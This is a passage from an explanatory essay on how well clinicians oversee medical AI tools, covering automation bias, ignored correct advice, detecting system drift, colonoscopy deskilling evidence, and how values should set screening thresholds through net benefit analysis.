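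### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Clinicians can also do badly by not following correct AI advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans with and without AI. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The software flagged all 100 scans that showed severe narrowing, 18 of the 50 with moderate narrowing, and none of the 50 with mild or no narrowing.

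The cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases without the AI and 83.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had accepted every flag, they would have found all of the severe cases but also had 18 false positives. They had the most trouble with patients whose valve was severely narrowed but had a lower pressure difference across it than usual. The AI flagged all of these patients, and the cardiologists still missed 28% of them. With the AI, they took 4.5 minutes per scan instead of 6.

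Playford and colleagues suspect that reporting habits are hard to change. Another likely reason is that the cardiologists had never used the software before the study, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's study first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. A cardiologist who doesn't know how accurate a system is has some reason to trust her own judgment instead. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Some of the study's authors work for Echo IQ, which has an interest in attributing the disappointing result to the cardiologists.

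Physicians can also fail to benefit from a capable language model, so deference is not the only danger. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and limited others to conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, the others 74%, and the model by itself 92%. The 16-point gap between the physicians with GPT-4 and the model alone is larger than the 14-point drop that planted errors caused among the physicians in Pakistan, but the two figures come from different cases and are only loosely comparable.

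Correct advice works better when the physician can act on it easily. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Turkey, then showed them the same images with marks from software that was right every time. Physicians at first saw no collapsed lung in 339 readings of the subtle cases. After seeing the mark, they said they would order a CT scan in 211 of these, or 62%. In some of the other 38%, the physician may have believed the software but seen no need for a CT scan.

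*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 52 clinical studies. AI improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* puts the gain over unaided clinicians at seven percentage points and reports that fewer than half of the clinician-AI pairs beat both. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the AI output together with the case than when they had to make a judgment first, which suggests that some measures meant to protect independent judgment also reduce how much AI helps.

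Reviews of narrower fields report broadly similar findings. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies and found that sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. The review describes the overall improvement as slight and not statistically significant. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model do not always do better than the model alone.

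If a clinician using an AI is less accurate than the AI alone, the clinician must be rejecting some of its correct answers, and if they are less accurate than they would be without it, they must be accepting some of its wrong ones. The same clinician can make both errors on the same day, and their average accuracy doesn't show this.

People may be poor at noticing whether AI advice is helping or misleading them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than students with unchanged accuracy did, so the students could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made their diagnoses better or worse.

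In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave different reasons for changing their assessment of a mammogram. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A trainee who looks at the image again is doing what oversight requires, but a count of changed answers doesn't distinguish this from trusting the AI without checking.

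### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have tested a language model in routine care at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool, AI Consult, reads what the clinician enters in the patient's record and comments on it. It shows green for no action, yellow for advice, and red for a problem the clinician should review, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). The study covered 39,849 visits, and its main finding was 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

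Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial in 16 of the network's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Neither comparison shows a clear effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

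In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A clinical officer may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test, but it is hard to believe that this explains most of these cases.

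Clinicians in these clinics ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. The panel judged only 42 of the 1,000 alerts to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Even if clinicians had followed all 42, that would have been far fewer than the 716 decisions the panel criticised.

Experts rated both the diagnoses and the treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, so detecting a health benefit from better treatment plans may require a far larger trial. The trial was also too small to rule out rare serious harm.

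### What the experiments imply for practice

Clinicians in experiments see wrong advice far more often than clinicians in Kenya did. If an experimenter planted an error in only one of every hundred cases, the study would need an impractical number of readings to measure how clinicians respond to errors. High error rates can also occur without planted errors. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a trial with 22 physicians in Japan, the AI's list of ten diagnoses omitted the correct one in half of the cases.

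| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) | Planted |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%) | Planted |
| *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List* | 8 of 16 (50%) | The AI's own |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 (36%) | The AI's own, in difficult cases |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 42 of 1,000 (4%) | The AI's own, in red alerts during routine care |

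A high share of wrong advice in a study makes the total harm look larger than it would be in a clinic. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the advice was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, they would be right in about 71% of all cases if 30% of the advice were wrong, and in about 80% if 5% were wrong. Both calculations assume the radiologists are equally easy to mislead, so the difference comes only from how often the advice is wrong.

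The figures from Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how good a system has to be to do more good than harm. Accurate predictions added 2.9 points and biased ones subtracted 11.3. If one patient in five got a biased prediction, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. If one in twenty did, clinicians would gain about 2 points overall. But the gains and losses would fall on different patients. If the model is biased about people over 80, for example, they bear the harm while younger patients benefit.

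Health Education England warned that clinicians may become less critical of AI advice when errors are rare. An experiment in which the AI errs more often than it does in practice can therefore understate how readily clinicians accept wrong advice, even while overstating how much harm that advice does per 1,000 patients.

The effect of wrong advice also depends on which cases it appears in. A system's own errors tend to come in difficult cases, where clinicians often go wrong anyway, as the hidden suggestions in Madrid showed. An experimenter can plant an error in a case that most physicians would otherwise get right, so accuracy can fall further. But a planted error may be cruder than a system's own and easier to spot. Nobody has compared the two kinds of error directly enough to say which effect is larger.

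A physician working from written cases, usually called vignettes, can't act on her doubts by examining the patient again, ordering a test or waiting a day to see what happens, all of which catch wrong diagnoses in practice. But she also has no other patients waiting. With 75 minutes for six cases, she has over 12 uninterrupted minutes for each, while the median consultation in the Kenyan trial took 11 minutes, including the time spent with the patient. The later trial of behavioural nudges among 72 AI-trained physicians also used six vignettes, so it has the same limits.

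Another problem with reader studies in screening is that they include such a high proportion of cases with disease. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, set out to examine how this affects radiologists, using equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists detect cancer in about one woman in 200, so an AI flag is much less likely to be correct there than in the study.

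### Evidence from screening

Computer-aided detection for mammograms performed worse in clinics than its early studies suggested. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and American clinics adopted the technology widely. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues found that centres using it sent more women for biopsies without clearly detecting more cancers. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared several hundred thousand mammograms read with and without it and found no improvement in accuracy. The promising early results came from selected images. Alarming results from selected images, such as clinicians often following wrong AI advice, may also be a poor guide to what happens in clinics.

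Results with current software are much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. If radiologists had accepted false flags as readily as Dratsch's participants accepted wrong ratings, they would probably have recalled many more healthy women.

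The trial also checked for omission errors by counting interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. Some of these are new, and others were missed by the radiologists. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. So even if reassuring scores from the software led radiologists to miss some cancers, radiologists using it missed no more overall than pairs of radiologists working without it.

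MASAI tested a whole screening programme, in which the AI's risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram. The results therefore don't show how often individual radiologists followed a wrong score. If the software was seldom wrong, the programme could do better than before even if radiologists were quite easy to mislead. It is also unknown whether finding the extra cancers will reduce deaths, or how many of them would never have caused harm.

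AI has also helped in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one such growth in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious spots on the screen, compared with 40.4% without the software. The doctor can check a mark in seconds by looking at the spot more closely, so a false mark causes little delay.

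Outside trials, records from hospitals and clinics mostly show how often clinicians agreed with the AI. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians saw a list of diagnoses from an AI. They chose the AI's top suggestion in 60.9% of visits and something on its list in 84.2%. The clinicians saw the list before they decided, so these figures don't show how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

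## Can clinicians tell when a system has begun to fail?

Catching a wrong output requires a judgement about one patient, while noticing that a system has become unreliable requires comparing its current error rate with its past one. A clinician may be able to do one and not the other. A radiologist might correctly reject four bad flags in a week without realising that she used to reject only one a week. A nurse might rightly suspect that the sepsis alerts have got worse without knowing which of today's alerts to ignore.

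A technical fault or a cyberattack can suddenly corrupt a system's output. Data drift is slower. It happens when the patients, the equipment or the way staff record information changes until new cases no longer resemble the ones the model learned from.

### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues simulated a failing system to see whether its users would notice. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its suggestions to make it less reliable after every ten recordings.

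| Recordings | AI correct | AI's errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 false positive | 81.45% |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 false positives, 1 false negative | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 false positives, 2 false negatives | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 false positives, 5 false negatives | 58.33%, also below unaided accuracy |

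In the last block, the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, so participants' 58.33% accuracy is also the rate at which they rejected its advice. This shows they were not following it blindly. But half of them had also classified each sound before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly across the four blocks. From the second block on, participants would have done better without the AI.

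The AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases. In those cases, the researchers also showed a picture of the heart sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline.

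One reason is that participants did not learn the right answers as they went along, so they had little to go on except how often they disagreed with the AI. A clinician who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree with it in 26% of cases when it is 90% accurate, in 44% when it is 60% accurate and in 80% when it is always wrong. In a block of ten cases, the drop from 90% to 60% would give her about two more disagreements, which she could put down to a run of difficult cases. The drop to zero should have been much easier to spot, but a clinician can't tell from a disagreement who is wrong, and if she has just read that the AI is 96% accurate, she may well blame herself.

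The participants' ratings suggest that many did. Schlicker and colleagues report that confidence fell faster than trust in the AI. Among participants who classified each sound first, confidence in their unaided answers had fallen by the third block, whereas trust fell clearly only by the fourth. The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory, and over the whole experiment the two fell by nearly the same amount on five-point scales, confidence from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. The fall in confidence is worrying even without the comparison, because the failing AI had made these participants doubt unaided answers that were about as accurate as before.

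Recording an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first were right in 52.08% of cases, while those who saw the AI's suggestion first were right in 64.58%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Scores varied widely with only 24 people in each group, so this gap could be due to chance, but the experiment does not support the idea that committing to an answer protects people from a failing system. Eight of the 24 who answered first noticed the decline when asked, as did 10 of the other 24.

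A real system would rarely collapse from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower or intermittent decline would be harder to notice. But a doctor on a ward can examine the patient and look at other test results, which these participants could not do.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians notice a bad system when they learn what happened to their patients. The study used 223 physicians recruited online. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered.

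In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the classification was useless for predicting who would benefit, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. Yet the physicians treated 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 55.7% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both, so their rating was about right for the patients they had treated less often and too high for the "highly sensitive" ones.

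The physicians' decisions made the false labels look true. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only 14 of the 30 others, because fewer of them got the drug. A doctor who compared the two groups would conclude that the AI had been right. To discover the error, she would have to compare only the treated patients across the two groups. The same can happen in a hospital whenever an AI's prediction affects a patient's care.

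In the second experiment, with another 118 physicians, patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug. The physicians still gave it to 78.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 36.8% of the "low sensitivity" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct answer was zero. Someone who treats nearly everyone in a group sees many recoveries after treatment and has few untreated patients to compare them with. This can't fully explain the ratings, because the physicians left most of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and still thought the drug worked moderately well for them.

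The experiments had no group without labels and none with labels from a human expert, so they don't show that attributing the labels to an AI mattered. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public who weren't explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. The task was also artificial. In practice, doctors know something about the disease and the patient, and they would normally expect someone else to have tested whether a drug works. But they also don't see 60 outcomes in a row, each within seconds of the decision. If physicians learn this little from immediate and complete feedback, they are unlikely to learn much from the feedback they get at work.

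### How much of the truth reaches a clinician

Suppose a clinician sees 20 cases a day and learns whether the AI was right in 2 of them. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes one error a day, and she discovers one every ten working days on average. If its error rate doubles to 10%, she discovers two in the same period, so her only sign of the change is one additional error every ten working days.

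Chance variation can easily hide a difference this small. At the old error rate, she would see two or more errors in 26% of ten-day periods. At the new rate, she would see one or none in 39% of them. She could tell the two rates apart fairly well if she tallied the errors in 150 cases where she had learned the truth, and raised the alarm if the count reached 13. This would give her a 75% chance of detecting the change and a 4% chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. Collecting that many cases would take her 75 working days, or fifteen weeks.

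This assumes that the two cases she hears about are typical of the rest. They usually aren't, because hospitals rarely follow up patients the AI didn't flag. In the screening example from the first section, the AI misses 10 of the 100 ill people among 10,000. If its sensitivity dropped from 90% to 80%, it would miss 20. At 20 cases a day, she would need 500 working days, or about two years, to see 10,000 people. The drop would add only ten missed patients over those two years, and some of them would be diagnosed at another hospital long after she had cleared them.

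Hospitals have used a poor system for a long time without realising it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

When a disease is rare, even a good system's alerts are mostly false, so the many false alerts that clinicians must have noticed would not by themselves have shown that the system was failing. The missed cases were the more serious fault, but a patient who never triggers an alert gives staff no particular reason to think about the model.

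### Losing the skill to disagree

With so few outcomes to learn from, a clinician must rely mainly on her own judgment to tell whether a system is failing. If her judgment gets worse, her disagreements with the AI become less informative. The clinician who was right 80% of the time saw disagreements rise from 26% to 44% of cases as the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. If she were right only 60% of the time, the same fall in accuracy would raise disagreements only from 42% to 48%, and she would have almost no chance of noticing.

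In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried that using AI would erode their skills. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

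The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In the study, it fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was marking polyps. They also suggest that the effect may have distorted trials of the AI. If doctors who use AI on some days get worse on the days without it, comparing the two sets of days makes the AI look more helpful than it is.

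But the patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubted that doctors with this much experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits.

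Another result suggests that something else changed at the centres. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced. If reliance on the AI were the only problem, one would expect them to do at least as well with it on as they had before. The drop in unaided detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every way in which patients from the waiting list might have differed from others. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall, although these were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change.

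Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who leaves some of the searching to the AI may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or to deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the study measured how often doctors found adenomas without AI, and finding them is one of the skills that hospitals would have to preserve.

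The researchers have become more cautious. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in the reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, they and a co-author called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no significant loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less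 experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before.

The two studies are compatible. When researchers measured their unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that doctors may lose some skill while they use AI and regain it later. Such a recovery would help doctors who give up AI, but most hospitals that introduce it intend to keep it, and oversight has to work while it is in use. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have detected a decline confined to very small growths. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

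Other follow-ups are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors may have improved with practice over that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. The evidence shows that doctors' unaided performance may fall during periods when they use AI, but not that it usually falls or that the loss lasts.

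### What an institution can detect

A hospital can combine what its clinicians see separately. If 30 clinicians each learn the truth in two cases a day, the hospital collects 150 cases in two and a half working days, while one clinician would need 75. The hospital can also look for outcomes that no clinician would hear about, by checking later records or following up a random sample of patients the system did not flag.

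Some warning signs appear before anyone knows the outcomes. In the screening example, the AI flags 10.8% of people. Suppose a scanner update raises this to 14%. A clinician who reads 100 scans a week would see about 14 flags instead of 11, a difference that often occurs by chance. A hospital that reads 2,500 scans a week would see about 350 instead of 270, which is far too large a difference to be chance. Someone would still have to find out whether the AI or the patients had changed.

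The number of flags is a poor guide to missed disease, however. If the AI's sensitivity halved from 90% to 45%, it would flag 1,035 people in 10,000 instead of 1,080, because most flags go to healthy people. The hospital would hardly notice the change. It would learn far more by following up 1,000 people without a flag, where it would expect to find about six missed cases instead of one. This takes a lot of work, but there is no easier way to discover that a system has begun to miss people.

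With enough outcomes, a hospital can also check whether the system is still well calibrated. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also watch for changes in how common a disease is and in which groups of patients the system is used for. A model might get worse only for patients over 80, and a doctor who sees three of them a week would be very unlikely to notice.

Hospitals can monitor clinicians as well as software. Van de Sande and colleagues propose measuring clinicians' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with the AI off. Without such periods, a hospital that always uses AI cannot know how well its doctors would do alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests tracking how often clinicians override the system. This might have revealed the problem in Schlicker's experiment, where participants rejected at most 29% of the AI's suggestions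 in the first ten cases and 58% in the last ten, although most did not notice that the system had got worse. However, nobody has yet validated override rates as a safety indicator, and a fall in them could mean either that the system has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking.

Besides tracking statistics, hospitals need the people who use the system to report its errors. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls for endoscopists to report errors such as missed polyps, in a way that adds little to their work. Doctors can only report the errors they notice, so the reports will be incomplete, but they can reveal a fault that is too rare to affect a hospital's averages. If the AI mixes up two patients' scans, the doctor in the room may be the only person who can catch the mistake in time.

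## Who should decide whether a system errs toward false positives or false negatives?

Whoever sets a system's operating threshold decides how many ill people it misses and how many healthy people it flags. A system can work as its developer intended and still make too many errors of the wrong kind. To judge the threshold, a hospital has to know how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm.

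### From harm and benefit to a threshold

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how the harm and benefit of a treatment determine when a doctor should give it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. Let the benefit, *B*, be how much better off an ill person is with treatment than without it, and let the harm, *H*, be how much worse off a healthy person is with treatment than without it.

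If a patient has a probability *p* of being ill, treatment has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The doctor should treat if the benefit is larger. The two are equal at the threshold *p*\*:

$$p^*B = (1-p^*)H \quad\text{so}\quad p^* = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit of treating a sick person is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Conversely, a doctor who treats at a risk of 10% but no lower is acting as if missing a case were nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. Nine of those ten biopsies are unnecessary, so her threshold is 10%.

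The threshold depends on what the doctor will do next as well as on how serious the disease is. Vickers and colleagues think a threshold of 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin biopsy, which is much safer. A more effective treatment also lowers the threshold. In another of their examples, a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only above a 10% risk of heart attack, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, it would be worth taking above a 5% risk.

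Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the threshold by a number that reflects the patient's preferences. Someone who minds the side effect twice as much as a heart attack should take the better drug only if their risk of a heart attack is above 10%. They also warn against using the original formula to predict an event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the formula would count the clot twice, once as the disease and once as the harm of leaving it untreated. The heart attack calculation avoids this by comparing the risk of the event directly with the harm of the drug.

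A flag from an AI system often leads to another test before any treatment. For this case, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives one risk threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. A doctor should test only patients whose risk lies between the two. For a screening system, *H* is therefore the harm of a needless follow-up test and of anything the test leads to.

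### Two settings of the same system

The hospital in the first section screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. At setting A, its system flags 90 of the ill and 990 of the healthy. If a higher threshold, setting B, gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, the system flags 80 ill people and 396 healthy ones.

Setting A finds 10 more ill people and produces 594 more false positives, or 59.4 for each additional case. It is better only if finding one more case does more good than 59.4 false positives do harm.

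In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit, which makes this comparison for any threshold:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

Here *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives and *N* is the number of people. The last fraction equals *H*/*B* and is the weight of one false positive relative to one true positive. At a *p*\* of 5% it is 5/95, so 19 false positives cancel out one true positive. At 1% it is 1/99, so 99 false positives cancel out one true positive.

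| Per 10,000 people | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 80 |
| False positives | 990 | 396 |
| Net benefit if one case is worth 19 false positives | 90 − 52.1 = 37.9 | 80 − 20.8 = 59.2 |
| Net benefit if one case is worth 99 false positives | 90 − 10 = 80 | 80 − 4 = 76 |

The ranking of the two settings reverses between the rows, even though the software and the patients are the same. A hospital that values detecting one case as much as avoiding 19 false positives should choose setting B by a wide margin, while one that values it as much as avoiding 99 should choose setting A.

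The choice affects only the 604 people whom the system flags at A but not at B. Ten of them are ill, so their average risk is 1.7%. Choosing A means deciding that people at this risk should have follow-up.

Developers often choose a threshold by a rule that looks purely technical. One such rule is to maximise overall accuracy, which counts a miss and a false positive as equally bad. Setting B is more accurate than setting A (95.8% against 90%), and flagging nobody would be more accurate still. Another common rule is to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Setting A scores higher on this index, at 0.80 against 0.76. The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Because healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1 in this example, using it amounts to treating finding one case as worth 99 false positives. If 10% of the people were ill, finding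 a case would be worth only 9. It is hard to see why finding a case should be worth so much less just because the disease is more common.

The rule for choosing a decision threshold can greatly change a system's sensitivity and specificity. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) compared two such rules on three AI systems that had read mammograms from 663,606 patients in Moscow. With Youden's index, the highest sensitivity was 72% and the lowest specificity was 75%. With the paper's own rule, the highest sensitivity rose to 99% and the lowest specificity fell to 48%. At 48% specificity, a system would flag more than half of healthy women.

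Pamova and colleagues describe their rule as a form of net benefit, but it subtracts true negatives where the standard formula subtracts false positives. It also does not require anyone to state how many false positives they would accept to detect one more cancer. The paper reports a threefold reduction in false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the lower specificity. The study is better evidence of how much the choice of threshold rule matters than of which rule to use.

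Even the standard formula doesn't determine how many false positives a case is worth. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, notes that the gain from a true positive and the loss from a false positive are unknown in most applications. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend calculating net benefit over the whole range of thresholds that a reasonable doctor or patient might hold. If everyone on a hospital's committee values a case at between 10 and 40 false positives, they should all prefer setting B, so they don't need to agree on a number.

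The system's scores also have to be well calibrated, because a man with a 40% risk of cancer might decline a biopsy if the software estimated his risk at 4%.

### Why accuracy figures can't settle the choice

Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments because of it, and Heather Douglas later developed the argument. Applied to a system that flags patients, it runs as follows:

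1. To flag a patient is to treat her as possibly ill on evidence that leaves room for error.
2. Someone must decide how much evidence is enough.
3. How much is enough depends on how bad each of the two possible errors would be.
4. How bad they would be is partly a question of values, which no measurement of accuracy can answer.

Settings A and B fit this description. The hospital knows exactly how many errors of each kind to expect, but it can't choose between the settings until it has compared how much each kind of error matters.

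A developer can avoid setting a threshold by having the software report a probability, such as a 3% risk, instead of flagging patients. But some value judgments come earlier, because researchers testing a system have to label past cases as ill or healthy, including the borderline ones. Pamova and colleagues counted mammograms in one intermediate BI-RADS category as normal because fewer than 2% of such findings are cancer. A woman who would want a biopsy at a risk of 1.5% might disagree. And if a screening programme receives 10,000 scores, someone still has to decide which of them lead to follow-up.

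The argument shows that somebody's values will affect the error rates. It leaves open whose they should be.

### The patient's claim

Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* that the patient's values should determine whether a system errs toward false positives or false negatives. People differ in how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, and respecting a patient's autonomy means making decisions about her that reflect how she weighs them. A programmer who sets one threshold for everybody ignores these differences. Birch and colleagues conclude that software should either show the probability of disease or combine it with the patient's values to make a recommendation.

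Suppose two women each have a 3% risk of breast cancer. Anna thinks a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so her threshold for a biopsy is 1% and she should have one. Maria thinks it is 19 times as bad, so her threshold is 5% and she should not. A system with a fixed threshold gives both women the same recommendation, so it will be wrong for one of them.

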